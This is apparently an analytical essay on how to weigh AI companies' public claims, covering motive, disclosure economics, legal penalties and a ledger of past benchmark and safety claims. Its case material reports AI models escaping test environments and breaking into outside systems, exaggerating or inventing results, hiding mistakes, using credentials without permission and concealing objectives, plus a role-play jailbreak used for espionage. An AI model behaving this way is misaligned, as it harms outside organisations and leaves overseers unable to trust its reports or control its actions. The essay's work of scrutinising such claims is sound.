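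Grading also helps with vague claims. A claim that nobody can test gets a 6 on NATO's scale, meaning its truth cannot be judged. That is more accurate than a 2 given because the company has a good reputation, or a 4 given out of general suspicion. The assessor can then note what would make the claim definite. For "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", that might be the longest problem Mythos 5 can solve without writing down its reasoning, how often it can sabotage a task without a monitor noticing, and the level on each test at which Anthropic would withdraw the claim.

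## Judging motive

It makes more sense to rate motive for each claim than for the developer as a whole. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. The first claim helped the company because customers, investors and officials all like to hear it, but the second, which few of them like to hear, didn't. An assessor who had already decided that Anthropic was candid, or that it was self-serving, would probably give both claims the same mark.

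### Who gains if people believe it

The assessor asks who would act differently if they believed a claim, and whether that would help the company. Customers might buy more or cancel. Investors might pay more for shares, regulators might intervene or hold off, rivals might speed up, and engineers might want to join. Investors mostly like a powerful model and regulators mostly like a safe one, so a company may try to make its model seem both powerful and safe in the same system card.

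| Claim | How belief helps the company | How belief hurts it | Direction of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our model is the best at coding | Customers buy it and engineers apply for jobs | Rivals work harder | For |
| It cannot help anyone build a biological weapon | The company can release it without costly safeguards | Hardly at all | For |
| It finds software flaws that experts missed | Security firms and investors are impressed | Officials may restrict it | Mixed |
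| It deceived staff during a test | Some safety researchers may want to study it | Customers hesitate and regulators ask questions | Mostly against |
| Our risk has risen | The company looks honest | Customers, investors and insurers worry | Mostly against |
| AI could be catastrophic | The technology sounds powerful | Governments may regulate it | Mixed |

Whether a claim serves the company's interest depends on what the company could have published instead. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The assessor can mark the increase as against the company's interest, because "very low" was more reassuring, and the level as in its favor, because "low" is still reassuring.

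Motive also depends on who is speaking. Staff who own shares have much the same interests as the company. A researcher who publicly contradicts the company may be risking their job, but may also gain standing with other researchers.

### Statements against interest

Courts have long given extra weight to statements that hurt the person who makes them. Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(3) lets US federal courts consider an absent person's statement if making it carried such a risk of prosecution, a lawsuit or financial loss that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

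The Supreme Court limited this rule in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a rented car. The driver admitted knowing about it and said that it belonged to a man named Williamson. The Court held that the rule covered only the parts of the confession that incriminated the driver, not those that merely blamed someone else, since mixing a lie with damaging truths is a good way to make the lie believable. The same caution applies to a system card. If a company admits that its model sometimes cheats on coding tasks, the assessor has a reason to believe that admission, but the admission is no reason to believe what the card says about biological weapons.

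How much a claim should change an assessor's belief depends partly on whether it favors the company. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that a model has no dangerous capability, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the company then says the model has none. Suppose also that companies say this 95% of the time when it is true and 50% of the time when it is false, including cases where an honest company's tests were too weak to find the capability. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9, so the odds become 7.6 to 1 and the assessor's belief rises from 80% to 88%.

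Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's risk has risen, and the company says that it has. If companies say this 60% of the time when it is true and 5% of the time when it is false, they are 12 times as likely to say it when it is true. Multiplying the initial odds of 1:4 by 12 gives 3:1, so the assessor's estimate rises from 20% to 75%.

Both results are sensitive to the figure for false statements, as two variations show. All the numbers are again illustrative.

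| Claim | Said if true | Said if false | Ratio | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 80% | 88% |
| The same, with heavy penalties for falsehood | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 80% | 95% |
| Our risk has risen | 60% | 5% | 12 | 20% | 75% |
| The same, where alarm attracts investors | 60% | 30% | 2 | 20% | 33% |

The statement in the last row has lost most of its value because the company now has a reason to make it whether or not it is true. This is the usual objection to taking AI companies' warnings at face value. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, saying that people might misuse it. Critics called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full version that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The caution may well have been sincere, but the publicity GPT-2 received showed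 that a warning can make a product famous.

A warning can also support rules that burden rivals. An analysis by the California Assembly lists Anthropic, which warns about catastrophic risk more than most companies, among the supporters of SB 53. The law's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These duties cover Anthropic but few start-ups, so the law doesn't fit the simplest suspicion, that a big company is using regulation to shut out small ones. But complying could still cost more for a large rival that had done less safety work.

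A company that makes its models sound dangerous risks government restrictions, such as the June 2026 export-control order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An assessor can often tell an advertisement from an admission by asking whether the fact would impress anyone. "Our model is so good at hacking that we must limit access" would impress many people, but learning that a company had left its bioweapon filters off for some users would probably impress far fewer.

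Actions that require a sacrifice are usually better evidence than warnings. Anthropic earns nothing from selling access to Model 2 because it decided not to release it. But it can still use the model internally, and it might have had commercial reasons for withholding it, such as the cost of running it.

### Talk that nobody can check

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) gives economists' standard model of how much an audience can learn from an interested party when making a claim carries no penalty and nobody can check it. The simple version below replaces their abstract sender with AI companies.

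1. A company knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, and every value is equally likely. An official does not know.
2. The official will give the model a level of freedom on the same scale and wants this to match its true safety. The company always wants 10 points more.
3. Suppose the official believed exact numbers. A company with a model at 60 would say 70. The official would learn to subtract 10, the company would add more, and the numbers would soon mean nothing.
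4. A cruder language can survive. The company says "poor" if the model is below 30 and "good" if it is above. The official takes "poor" to mean 15 and "good" to mean 65, the middle of each range.
5. The company now has no reason to lie. If its model is at 20, it wants a freedom level of 30. "Poor" gets it 15 and "good" gets it 65, so "poor" is closer. At exactly 30 it wants 40, which is 25 points from either answer. Above that it prefers "good".

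With a bias of 10 points, the language can have at most two words. The dividing line between them is at 50 minus twice the bias, so it moves down as interests diverge. At a bias of 25 points, the line reaches zero and the company says "good" whatever the truth is. Even with a smaller bias, the official may ignore everything the company says, and then the company has no reason to choose its words carefully.

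The model helps explain why companies describe risk with words such as "low" and "very low", although uncertainty would also produce vague words. It also predicts that bad news will be more precise than good news. "Poor" narrows the AI model's safety to a range of 30 points, while "good" leaves a range of 70. An assessor should therefore expect a reassuring rating to cover a wide range of situations, including some that are not very reassuring.

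The official in this example knows how large the company's bias is and is the only listener. A real developer has several audiences. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that a second audience can make a speaker more believable. If a company would exaggerate its model's power to investors and understate it to regulators, neither group should believe what it hears in private. A single public statement can be credible to both, because overstating the model's power would hurt the company with regulators and understating it would hurt the company with investors. So an assessor may have reason to trust a system card more than a closed briefing, even though the briefing contains more detail.

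### Why silence ought to look bad

When a claim can be checked, the company can keep quiet, but it can't get away with a false number. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, such a company should disclose everything.

Suppose five companies have filters that block 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of attacks. If none of them publishes its figure, customers assume the average, 50%. The companies at 90% and 70% do better by publishing, so they publish. Customers now know that the silent companies average 30%, and the company at 50% publishes too. The average for the remaining two is 20%, so the company at 30% also publishes. Only the company at 10% stays silent, and customers can infer that its filter is the worst of the five.

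Companies don't disclose everything, so some of the conditions must not hold. For example, publishing can help attackers or rivals. When some companies have good reasons to say nothing, a company with mediocre results can also stay silent without giving that away.

Customers also may not know whether a company has a result to disclose. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this uncertainty is enough to protect companies that withhold bad news, because customers can't tell them from companies that never ran the test. A company can also avoid learning the result by not running the test. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite found in the same year that a rule forcing sellers to disclose test results can make them test less.

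Audiences are also often too trusting. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021), players who saw that someone had withheld a number guessed that it was better than withheld numbers usually were. The players who withheld numbers profited from this.

The argument has a further problem when applied to AI, because it assumes everyone agrees on which results are good. A high score for hacking may please investors and alarm officials, so a company might keep quiet about a high score or a low one.

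An assessor can improve some of these conditions by asking directly whether staff ran a particular test. A "no" is useful, and a refusal to answer is a stronger reason for suspicion than a blank in a system card, which may only mean that there was nothing to disclose. California law also does some of this. Under SB 53, a large developer that releases a new frontier model, defined by the computing power used in training, must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results.

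### What a false statement costs

Developers have more reason to be accurate when a false claim can bring legal penalties. Those penalties vary enormously between documents, so the same sentence can deserve more weight in a share prospectus than in an interview.

Section 22757.12(e) of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), forbids a frontier model developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models". The ban also covers statements about how the developer manages that risk and, for large developers, whether they follow their own safety frameworks. It applies to any such statement, which seems to include blog posts and interviews as well as system cards.

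The law's ban on false statements does not apply to a statement "made in good faith and … reasonable under the circumstances". This exception may therefore cover a company that honestly reports a weak test, if relying on the test was reasonable. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A false claim about how a chatbot handles users in distress would usually fall outside that definition.

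The clause has been in force since January 1, 2026. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) lists the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large developers, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The California Assembly's analysis shows that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception while discussing the bill.

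Section 1421(4) of New York's RAISE Act has almost the same ban and the same exception (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Section 1427 caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and it gives private citizens no right to sue. The original caps were ten times higher (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Governor Kathy Hochul has signed the final version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

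Both laws could still lose their force. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would bar states for three years from enforcing laws on AI model development. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill, would create federal oversight with yearly outside audits. In late November, the privacy group EPIC was still arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

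The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and has no penalties of its own. Companies that sign it send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, and the public may see only a summary. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, however, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives regulators incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power since August 2, 2026.

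US securities law is the harshest of these regimes. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company that sells shares to the public is liable for any material falsehood or misleading omission in its registration statement. Investors do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and good faith is no defense for the company itself. Investors can also sue under Rule 10b-5 over misleading statements made elsewhere, such as in a system card, but then they have to prove intent or recklessness.

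| Where the statement appears | Defense | Most it could cost | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any statement on catastrophic risk, under SB 53 | Good faith and reasonable | $1 million per violation | Attorney General |
| The same, under the RAISE Act from 2027 | Good faith and reasonable | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney General |
| Information given to EU regulators | No intent or negligence | 3% of annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
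| US share-offering document | None for the company, if the error is material | Investors' resulting losses, up to the offer price | Investors and the market regulator |

Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that rate the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, so it would hardly notice a state fine, although it might notice the lawsuit and the headlines. By contrast, 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion.

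The penalties may also discourage useful statements. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that a company worried about misleading anyone will find it safest to say nothing about catastrophic risk. SB 53 limits this by requiring some disclosures, but it doesn't require anyone to speak frankly in interviews. An assessor who finds that executives have become quieter about risk since January 2026 should consider that they may be following legal advice.

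### Two readings of Anthropic's share filing

Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering on October 26, 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picks out several of its warnings about misalignment. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. If they were misaligned, they could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic says its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result.

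On one reading, these are statements against interest. A company about to ask investors for tens of billions of dollars told them that it might lose the ability to tell whether its product was safe. The admission also weakens the company's other claims, since the August risk report relies heavily on models being bad at concealment. And Anthropic knows that candor can hurt it, since it warned that its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*).

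The other reading is that the warnings did Anthropic almost no harm and may have helped it. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) points out that every company has to list its risks when it goes public. The law punishes a company for leaving out a serious risk but hardly ever for mentioning too many, so lawyers include almost everything. Anthropic's list ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, so the danger was not news to investors. Investors could also take the warnings as a sign that the technology was extremely powerful.

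*Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion. The shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, while US stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The warnings didn't ruin the sale, but we can't tell whether they helped it, because nobody knows what the shares would have fetched without them.

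Mowshowitz thinks that the filing errs in the opposite direction and that Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating misalignment mostly as a routine problem. The State of AI, a commentary site, describes a legal bind in which strong language would give hostile lawyers a signed admission, while the company's own alignment researchers could contradict mild language. If Mowshowitz is right, the company privately considers the risk worse than it says in public, so even an alarming document can understate what a developer believes.

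The two readings fit different sentences. The warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is very weak evidence, because Anthropic had said similar things for years and would have included it in almost any circumstances. The statement that its models have become better at concealment deserves more weight, because it describes something unflattering that has already happened, and inventing it would have meant making a false statement to investors. The prediction that measurement may become harder falls in between, since "may" commits the company to little.

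The filing also disclosed that four models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. Companies have a legal reason to be open about past events like these. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for describing security failures as a possibility without disclosing a flaw that staff had already found. But Anthropic had already published the incidents, so an assessor who had counted them once shouldn't count them again. The only new evidence is that the company was willing to repeat the account in a document where an error could be very expensive.

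### What drug trials show about sponsorship

Medicine has the best measurements of the typical size of the bias when a company pays for research on its own product, because companies and public bodies often fund trials of similar drugs. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for the research network Cochrane, combined evidence from 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who paid for them.

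Sponsorship is a reason to discount a study's results, but not to ignore them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If the products in both groups were equally good, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that sponsorship accounted for about one in five favorable results from sponsored studies (0.27 / 1.27 = 21%).

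The sponsored studies scored about the same as others on the usual checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The bias probably came from choices that these checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one. Heres and colleagues (2006) found that in head-to-head trials of antipsychotic drugs, 90% of the industry-funded studies favored the sponsor's own drug, so two drugs could each beat the other depending on which company paid for the trial.

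Conclusions also matched results less often in the sponsored studies. Simula described the same problem when it said the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 card put unfavorable results under a reassuring headline.

The effect should run in the same direction for AI, since developers have similar incentives and more freedom to choose their tests, but its size will probably differ. Drug companies have to register many of their trials in advance, and regulators can inspect the data. AI developers face much less of this, which suggests a larger bias. But anyone can repeat some tests on a public model within hours, so a company that exaggerates a coding score may quickly be embarrassed.

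The evidence on sponsorship is weakest for harmful side effects, which are the closest match to dangerous capabilities and so matter most to an assessor of AI risk. The Cochrane estimate was 1.37, but the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsorship might have made reports of harm much more favorable or somewhat less favorable.

A drug company nearly always wants its product to do well, whereas an AI company may want a high score on one test and a low score on another. Assessors can therefore compare how hard the company tried on each test, a check that medicine lacks. If staff gave the model the best tools and many attempts on a coding test, but few tools and a single attempt on a test of weapons knowledge, the difference in effort serves the company's interest, and the low score deserves less trust than the high one.

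## Judging track record

An assessor can infer from a company's motives which way it might bend a claim. To judge how often it does, the assessor needs a record of the company's earlier claims and how they turned out. Most people rely on memory instead, so they remember one notorious test score and forget the dozens that nobody had reason to complain about.

A table with five columns is enough: the claim, its date, what later checked it, the outcome, and how the developer responded. It works best if the assessor copies the claim word for word and records its date as soon as it appears, before anyone disputes it.

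It also helps to save the page where a claim appears, because companies may edit it later. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of OpenAI's September 3, 2026 launch post for its GPT-6 Astra model. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, was 4.2% in the early copies, 2% in a copy from 5:20 that afternoon, and 4.2% again by the next day. The score listed for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on a hard math test changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. An assessor who noted a score that afternoon without saving the page would need someone else's archived copy to back it up.

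The column for checks should record what kinds of errors each check could catch. For example, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's August argument about misalignment using only the company's internal risk report. They could find weak reasoning that way, but had little chance of finding a wrong number.

### Five outcomes

A claim is **false** if it was wrong when the company made it. It is **misleading** if the company can defend every word but an ordinary reader would still believe something untrue. It is **unsupported** if the evidence offered does not establish it, whether or not it is true. It is **overtaken** if it was right at the time but the world has since changed, and **confirmed** if someone who could have found it wrong has checked it and agreed. Any other claim is **open**, and most claims will be if the grading is honest.

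People often confuse unsupported claims with false ones. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion, which is different from finding that the risk was high. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. By November, METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 had been low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic's August report therefore needs at least two rows in a track record, with different outcomes.

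"Overtaken" is the outcome most open to abuse, because a company can use later progress to excuse a claim that was wrong at the time. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later it wasn't, at least across the software industry. Amodei then said that it was true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. The original forecast wasn't limited to those companies, so graders should enter "false" in its row, however much AI's share of code has risen since.

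### Test scores

OpenAI's claim about its o3 model shows how two honestly run tests can give different results. The research institute Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In December 2024, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that o3 could solve over 25% of them, while every model then available scored below 2%. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it.

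Chance would almost never produce a gap that wide on tests of this size, but differences between the tests might explain it. According to BusinessGhana, Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software or let the model compute for longer, and perhaps used an older set of 180 problems where Epoch used 290. The model had also changed. OpenAI staff said they had tuned the released o3 for cost, speed and everyday use.

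Results from a second test make the change of model a good explanation. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests models on visual puzzles, gave the December preview a score of 76%, or 88% with far more computing. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on its medium one. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview.

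OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score that matched Epoch's, so Chen's claim was probably not false, though it was misleading for anyone who expected to use the model that scored 25%. That score is harder to verify because OpenAI never released that model to the public. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned the problems and had access to most of the solutions, but that doesn't show that it trained o3 on them.

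Meta's case is worse. When it launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised second place on LMArena, a site where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which customers couldn't download. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and LMArena changed its rules. Meta denied that it had artificially boosted its scores. Yann LeCun, formerly its chief AI scientist, later admitted the company had "fudged" the results, as Forlini recounts.

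Other companies have made claims that depended on uneven comparisons. In December 2023, Google advertised that its Gemini Ultra model had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a broad exam, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Gemini's score came from a method that drew on 32 attempts at each question, while GPT-4's came from a simpler method. Gemini also beat GPT-4 when both used the 32-attempt method, but when both used the simpler one, it scored 83.7% and fell behind. In February 2025, xAI published a chart in which its Grok 3 model beat OpenAI's o3-mini on a math contest. The chart left out o3-mini's score based on its most common answer across 64 attempts, but included that kind of score for Grok. An xAI founder replied that OpenAI had published similar charts.

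In the best-known Chinese case, the mistake was mostly the readers'. In December 2024, DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million, and many reports treated this as the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek had written that the figure covered only the official training, not earlier research and experiments. A track record compiled from headlines would have wrongly counted the error as DeepSeek's. The company's test scores were easier to check because it let anyone download its models. Engineers at Hugging Face reproduced DeepSeek's published scores on one math contest for several of its smaller R1 models, to within one to three standard deviations.

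Confirmed claims get less attention, so the assessor has to look for them. In July 2025, Google said that a Gemini model had earned a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The contest's own graders had marked the answers. OpenAI announced the same score for one of its models but had chosen the graders itself, so Google's claim was better verified when it was announced. Anthropic's July 2026 attack on HAWK, a proposed digital-signature standard, is also a confirmed claim. HAWK's designers withdrew the proposal the next day.

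Sometimes a check confirms less than it seems to. In its launch post, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test from the nonprofit ARC Prize. ARC Prize measured 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness (the set of tools a model works with) and 63% with the test's standard harness. Both scores beat those of every other public model. The row should read "confirmed, with a powerful harness" and include the 63% beside it.

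### The Erdős problems

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers, which was useful to mathematicians but not what Weil had described. Weil deleted the post.

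Three months later, AI systems from OpenAI and the start-up Harmonic solved problem 728 on the same list, and the proof-checking program Lean verified their proof. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a famous question in optimization, and Lean verified it too.

Despite these successes, the 2025 claim was false and not just premature, because Weil was describing particular problems that GPT-5 had not solved. That doesn't make the proofs less certain. Claims at the top of the order of verifiability can be confirmed with a checker, so the company's reputation hardly matters. But Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, not whether someone published the same result decades ago. Overlooking earlier publications was the mistake in 2025. To assess a claim that a result is new, the assessor still needs people who know the literature, and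 the company's record still matters.

### An espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, and that the AI had done 80–90% of the work. The company had noticed the group in mid-September. The attackers had tricked Claude with extended role-playing, according to The Blaze's *'Unprecedented'*.

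Many security researchers were unconvinced. Anthropic had published none of the usual technical traces, such as network addresses or fingerprints of malicious files, that would let other defenders look for the same attackers. Some critics suspected marketing, or an attempt to win regulation that would suit the company. Anthropic itself wrote that Claude had often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. A day after publication, the company corrected its figure for the speed of the attack from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

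The report made at least three claims: that an AI could do most of the work in such an attack, that it did 80–90% in this one, and that China was behind it. Events in 2026 have largely confirmed the first. Claude models broke into real organizations during tests, working alone for between 10 and 34 hours at a time. Not all the evidence comes from Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. However, most of these models were newer than the one the attackers used, and the incidents can't show who the attackers were or how much they did by hand. The other two claims still appear to depend on Anthropic's own account, so they remain unresolved.

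### The incident that Anthropic missed

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic began searching its own records on July 23, had found three break-ins by the end of July 24, and disclosed them on July 30. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet.

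Anthropic had missed other such runs because, to move quickly, it had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a whole set of them. One of the missed transcripts recorded a January attack by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic discovered the omission itself in August, because it had to gather a complete set of transcripts to share with METR for an upcoming investigation.

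The wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as the first, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. The initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed about 2% of the transcripts to Claude. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding all four again is a small point in the search's favor, though its designers already knew what they looked like.

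The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could run a search this large, and that Anthropic still took until August to find an incident from January. Laws that require companies to report incidents usually apply only once the company knows about them, so a developer with no incidents on record may have searched less.

Anthropic revised its explanation as well as its count. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, on the grounds that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. By September, it had withdrawn that claim. Staff had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly attacked anyway, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies that saw the same evidence without the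 earlier context were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic now blamed biased reasoning and recklessness, and admitted that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

| What Anthropic said on July 30 | What it said in September | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| It had found three incidents | There were four | True of the runs searched, but incomplete |
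| The earliest dated from April | One was from January | False |
| They were closer to an operational failure | Claude's reasoning was biased and its behavior reckless | Withdrawn |
| The newest model stopped when it realized its target was real | In most reruns it kept attacking, so stopping may have been luck | True, but misleading |
| Safeguards on released models would have blocked the behavior | Cyber filters would have blocked all three original incidents | Supported by the company's own test |

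The January attack also affects an older row. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* criticized parts of Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage, but agreed with the conclusion. Neither organization knew then that an early version of the model had already broken into outside systems. The attack was far from a catastrophe and does not refute the conclusion, but the reviewers would surely have wanted to know about it. The assessor should date each confirmation and reopen it when relevant facts come to light.

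### A sample ledger

| Claim | Date | What checked it | Outcome | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Gemini Ultra beats GPT-4 on MMLU | Dec. 2023 | Scores by the same method, in Google's own paper | Misleading | Had published both sets of scores |
| OpenAI: o3 solves over 25% of FrontierMath | Dec. 2024 | Epoch AI's test of the released model | Misleading | Said the product was tuned for other uses |
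| DeepSeek: scores of smaller R1 models | Jan. 2025 | Hugging Face's reproduction | Confirmed | None needed |
| xAI: Grok 3 beats o3-mini at math | Feb. 2025 | The score missing from the chart | Misleading | Accused OpenAI of the same thing |
| Anthropic: AI will write 90% of code in 3–6 months | Mar. 2025 | The calendar | False | Narrowed the claim afterwards |
| Meta: Llama 4 is second on LMArena | Apr. 2025 | LMArena's ranking of the public version | Misleading | Denied boosting scores |
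| Google: gold-medal score at the Olympiad | Jul. 2025 | The contest's graders | Confirmed | None needed |
| OpenAI: GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | Oct. 2025 | The keeper of the list | False | Deleted the post |
| Anthropic: AI did 80–90% of an espionage campaign | Nov. 2025 | Nothing public | Open | Corrected a different detail |
| Anthropic: risk from automated research is very low | Feb. 2026 | METR's review | Unsupported | METR expected a revision |
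| Anthropic: three incidents | Jul. 2026 | Its own wider search | Incomplete | Published the fourth and withdrew its diagnosis |
| OpenAI: Astra scores 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3 | Sep. 2026 | ARC Prize's test | Confirmed, with a powerful harness | Acknowledged that the harness matters |

### Whether a correction should help or hurt

A correction proves that the company made a mistake, which is a reason to lower the grade, but it also suggests that the company looks for its mistakes and admits them, which is a reason to raise it.

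Corrections are a good sign only if they come from careful checking rather than careless work, and a simple count can't distinguish the two. Suppose two companies each make 100 claims and get 20 wrong. The first finds and corrects 10 of its errors, so 10 of its 90 uncorrected claims (11%) are wrong. The second corrects nothing, so 20% of its claims are wrong, and the first company is the better source. But if the first had made 40 errors and corrected 20, then 20 of its 80 uncorrected claims (25%) would be wrong, and the second would be the better source.

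The details of a correction usually help in judging a company's track record. It matters who found the error, whether admitting it hurt the company, whether readers could see the change, and whether the company explained the cause. Anthropic's September correction does well on most of these. The company found the missing incident itself, though an outside investigator was on the way. Its new account was more damaging than the old one and explained how the search had failed. OpenAI's edits to its Astra post do worse because readers needed archived copies to see them, though some of the edits favored Anthropic's models, so not all were self-serving. Weil deleted a false claim, which also removed the evidence that it had been made.

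The assessor should also note whether the original errors made the developer look better or worse. Honest mistakes should include some of each. The main errors in Anthropic's July post all made the company or its models look better. The September post at first overstated how long a malicious package had stayed online and how many systems one model had entered, two small errors that made things look worse. Anthropic fixed both in a dated note. These are too few errors to establish a pattern, especially since the July ones came from a single hurried investigation, but a ledger would reveal a pattern if one developed.

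Disclosures of old problems need the same treatment. In September 2026, OpenAI revealed six incidents from the previous year in which its models had, among other things, hidden mistakes and used credentials without permission. It said its earlier disclosures had been too ad hoc, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026). An assessor who had taken OpenAI's silence that year to mean there were no incidents has to revise those rows. If OpenAI follows its new reporting process, its next silence will be somewhat better evidence that no incidents occurred. Mowshowitz thought slightly better of Anthropic after its August report because it had volunteered so many failures. He did so on the condition that Anthropic is not silently leaving out the worst ones, which an assessor cannot confirm from a list of published corrections.

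So a correction should nearly always lower the grade of other claims that depend on the same method. After August, for example, any count based on an AI agent's search deserved less trust. The source's own grade can stay the same, or rise a little if the source made the correction promptly, visibly and against its own interest. It should fall if outsiders had to force the correction, or if the source keeps making the same kind of error.

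### What eight out of ten is worth

Suppose an assessor has checked ten of a company's claims and eight held up. The obvious estimate is that 80% of its claims are true, but ten cases are too few to take that at face value. A common approach is to start by treating every possible rate, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The estimate is then:

(claims that held + 1) / (claims checked + 2) = (8 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 75%

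The full result is a beta distribution with parameters 9 and 3, and 95% of it lies between about 48% and 94%. The company might be right anywhere from about half the time to nearly always.

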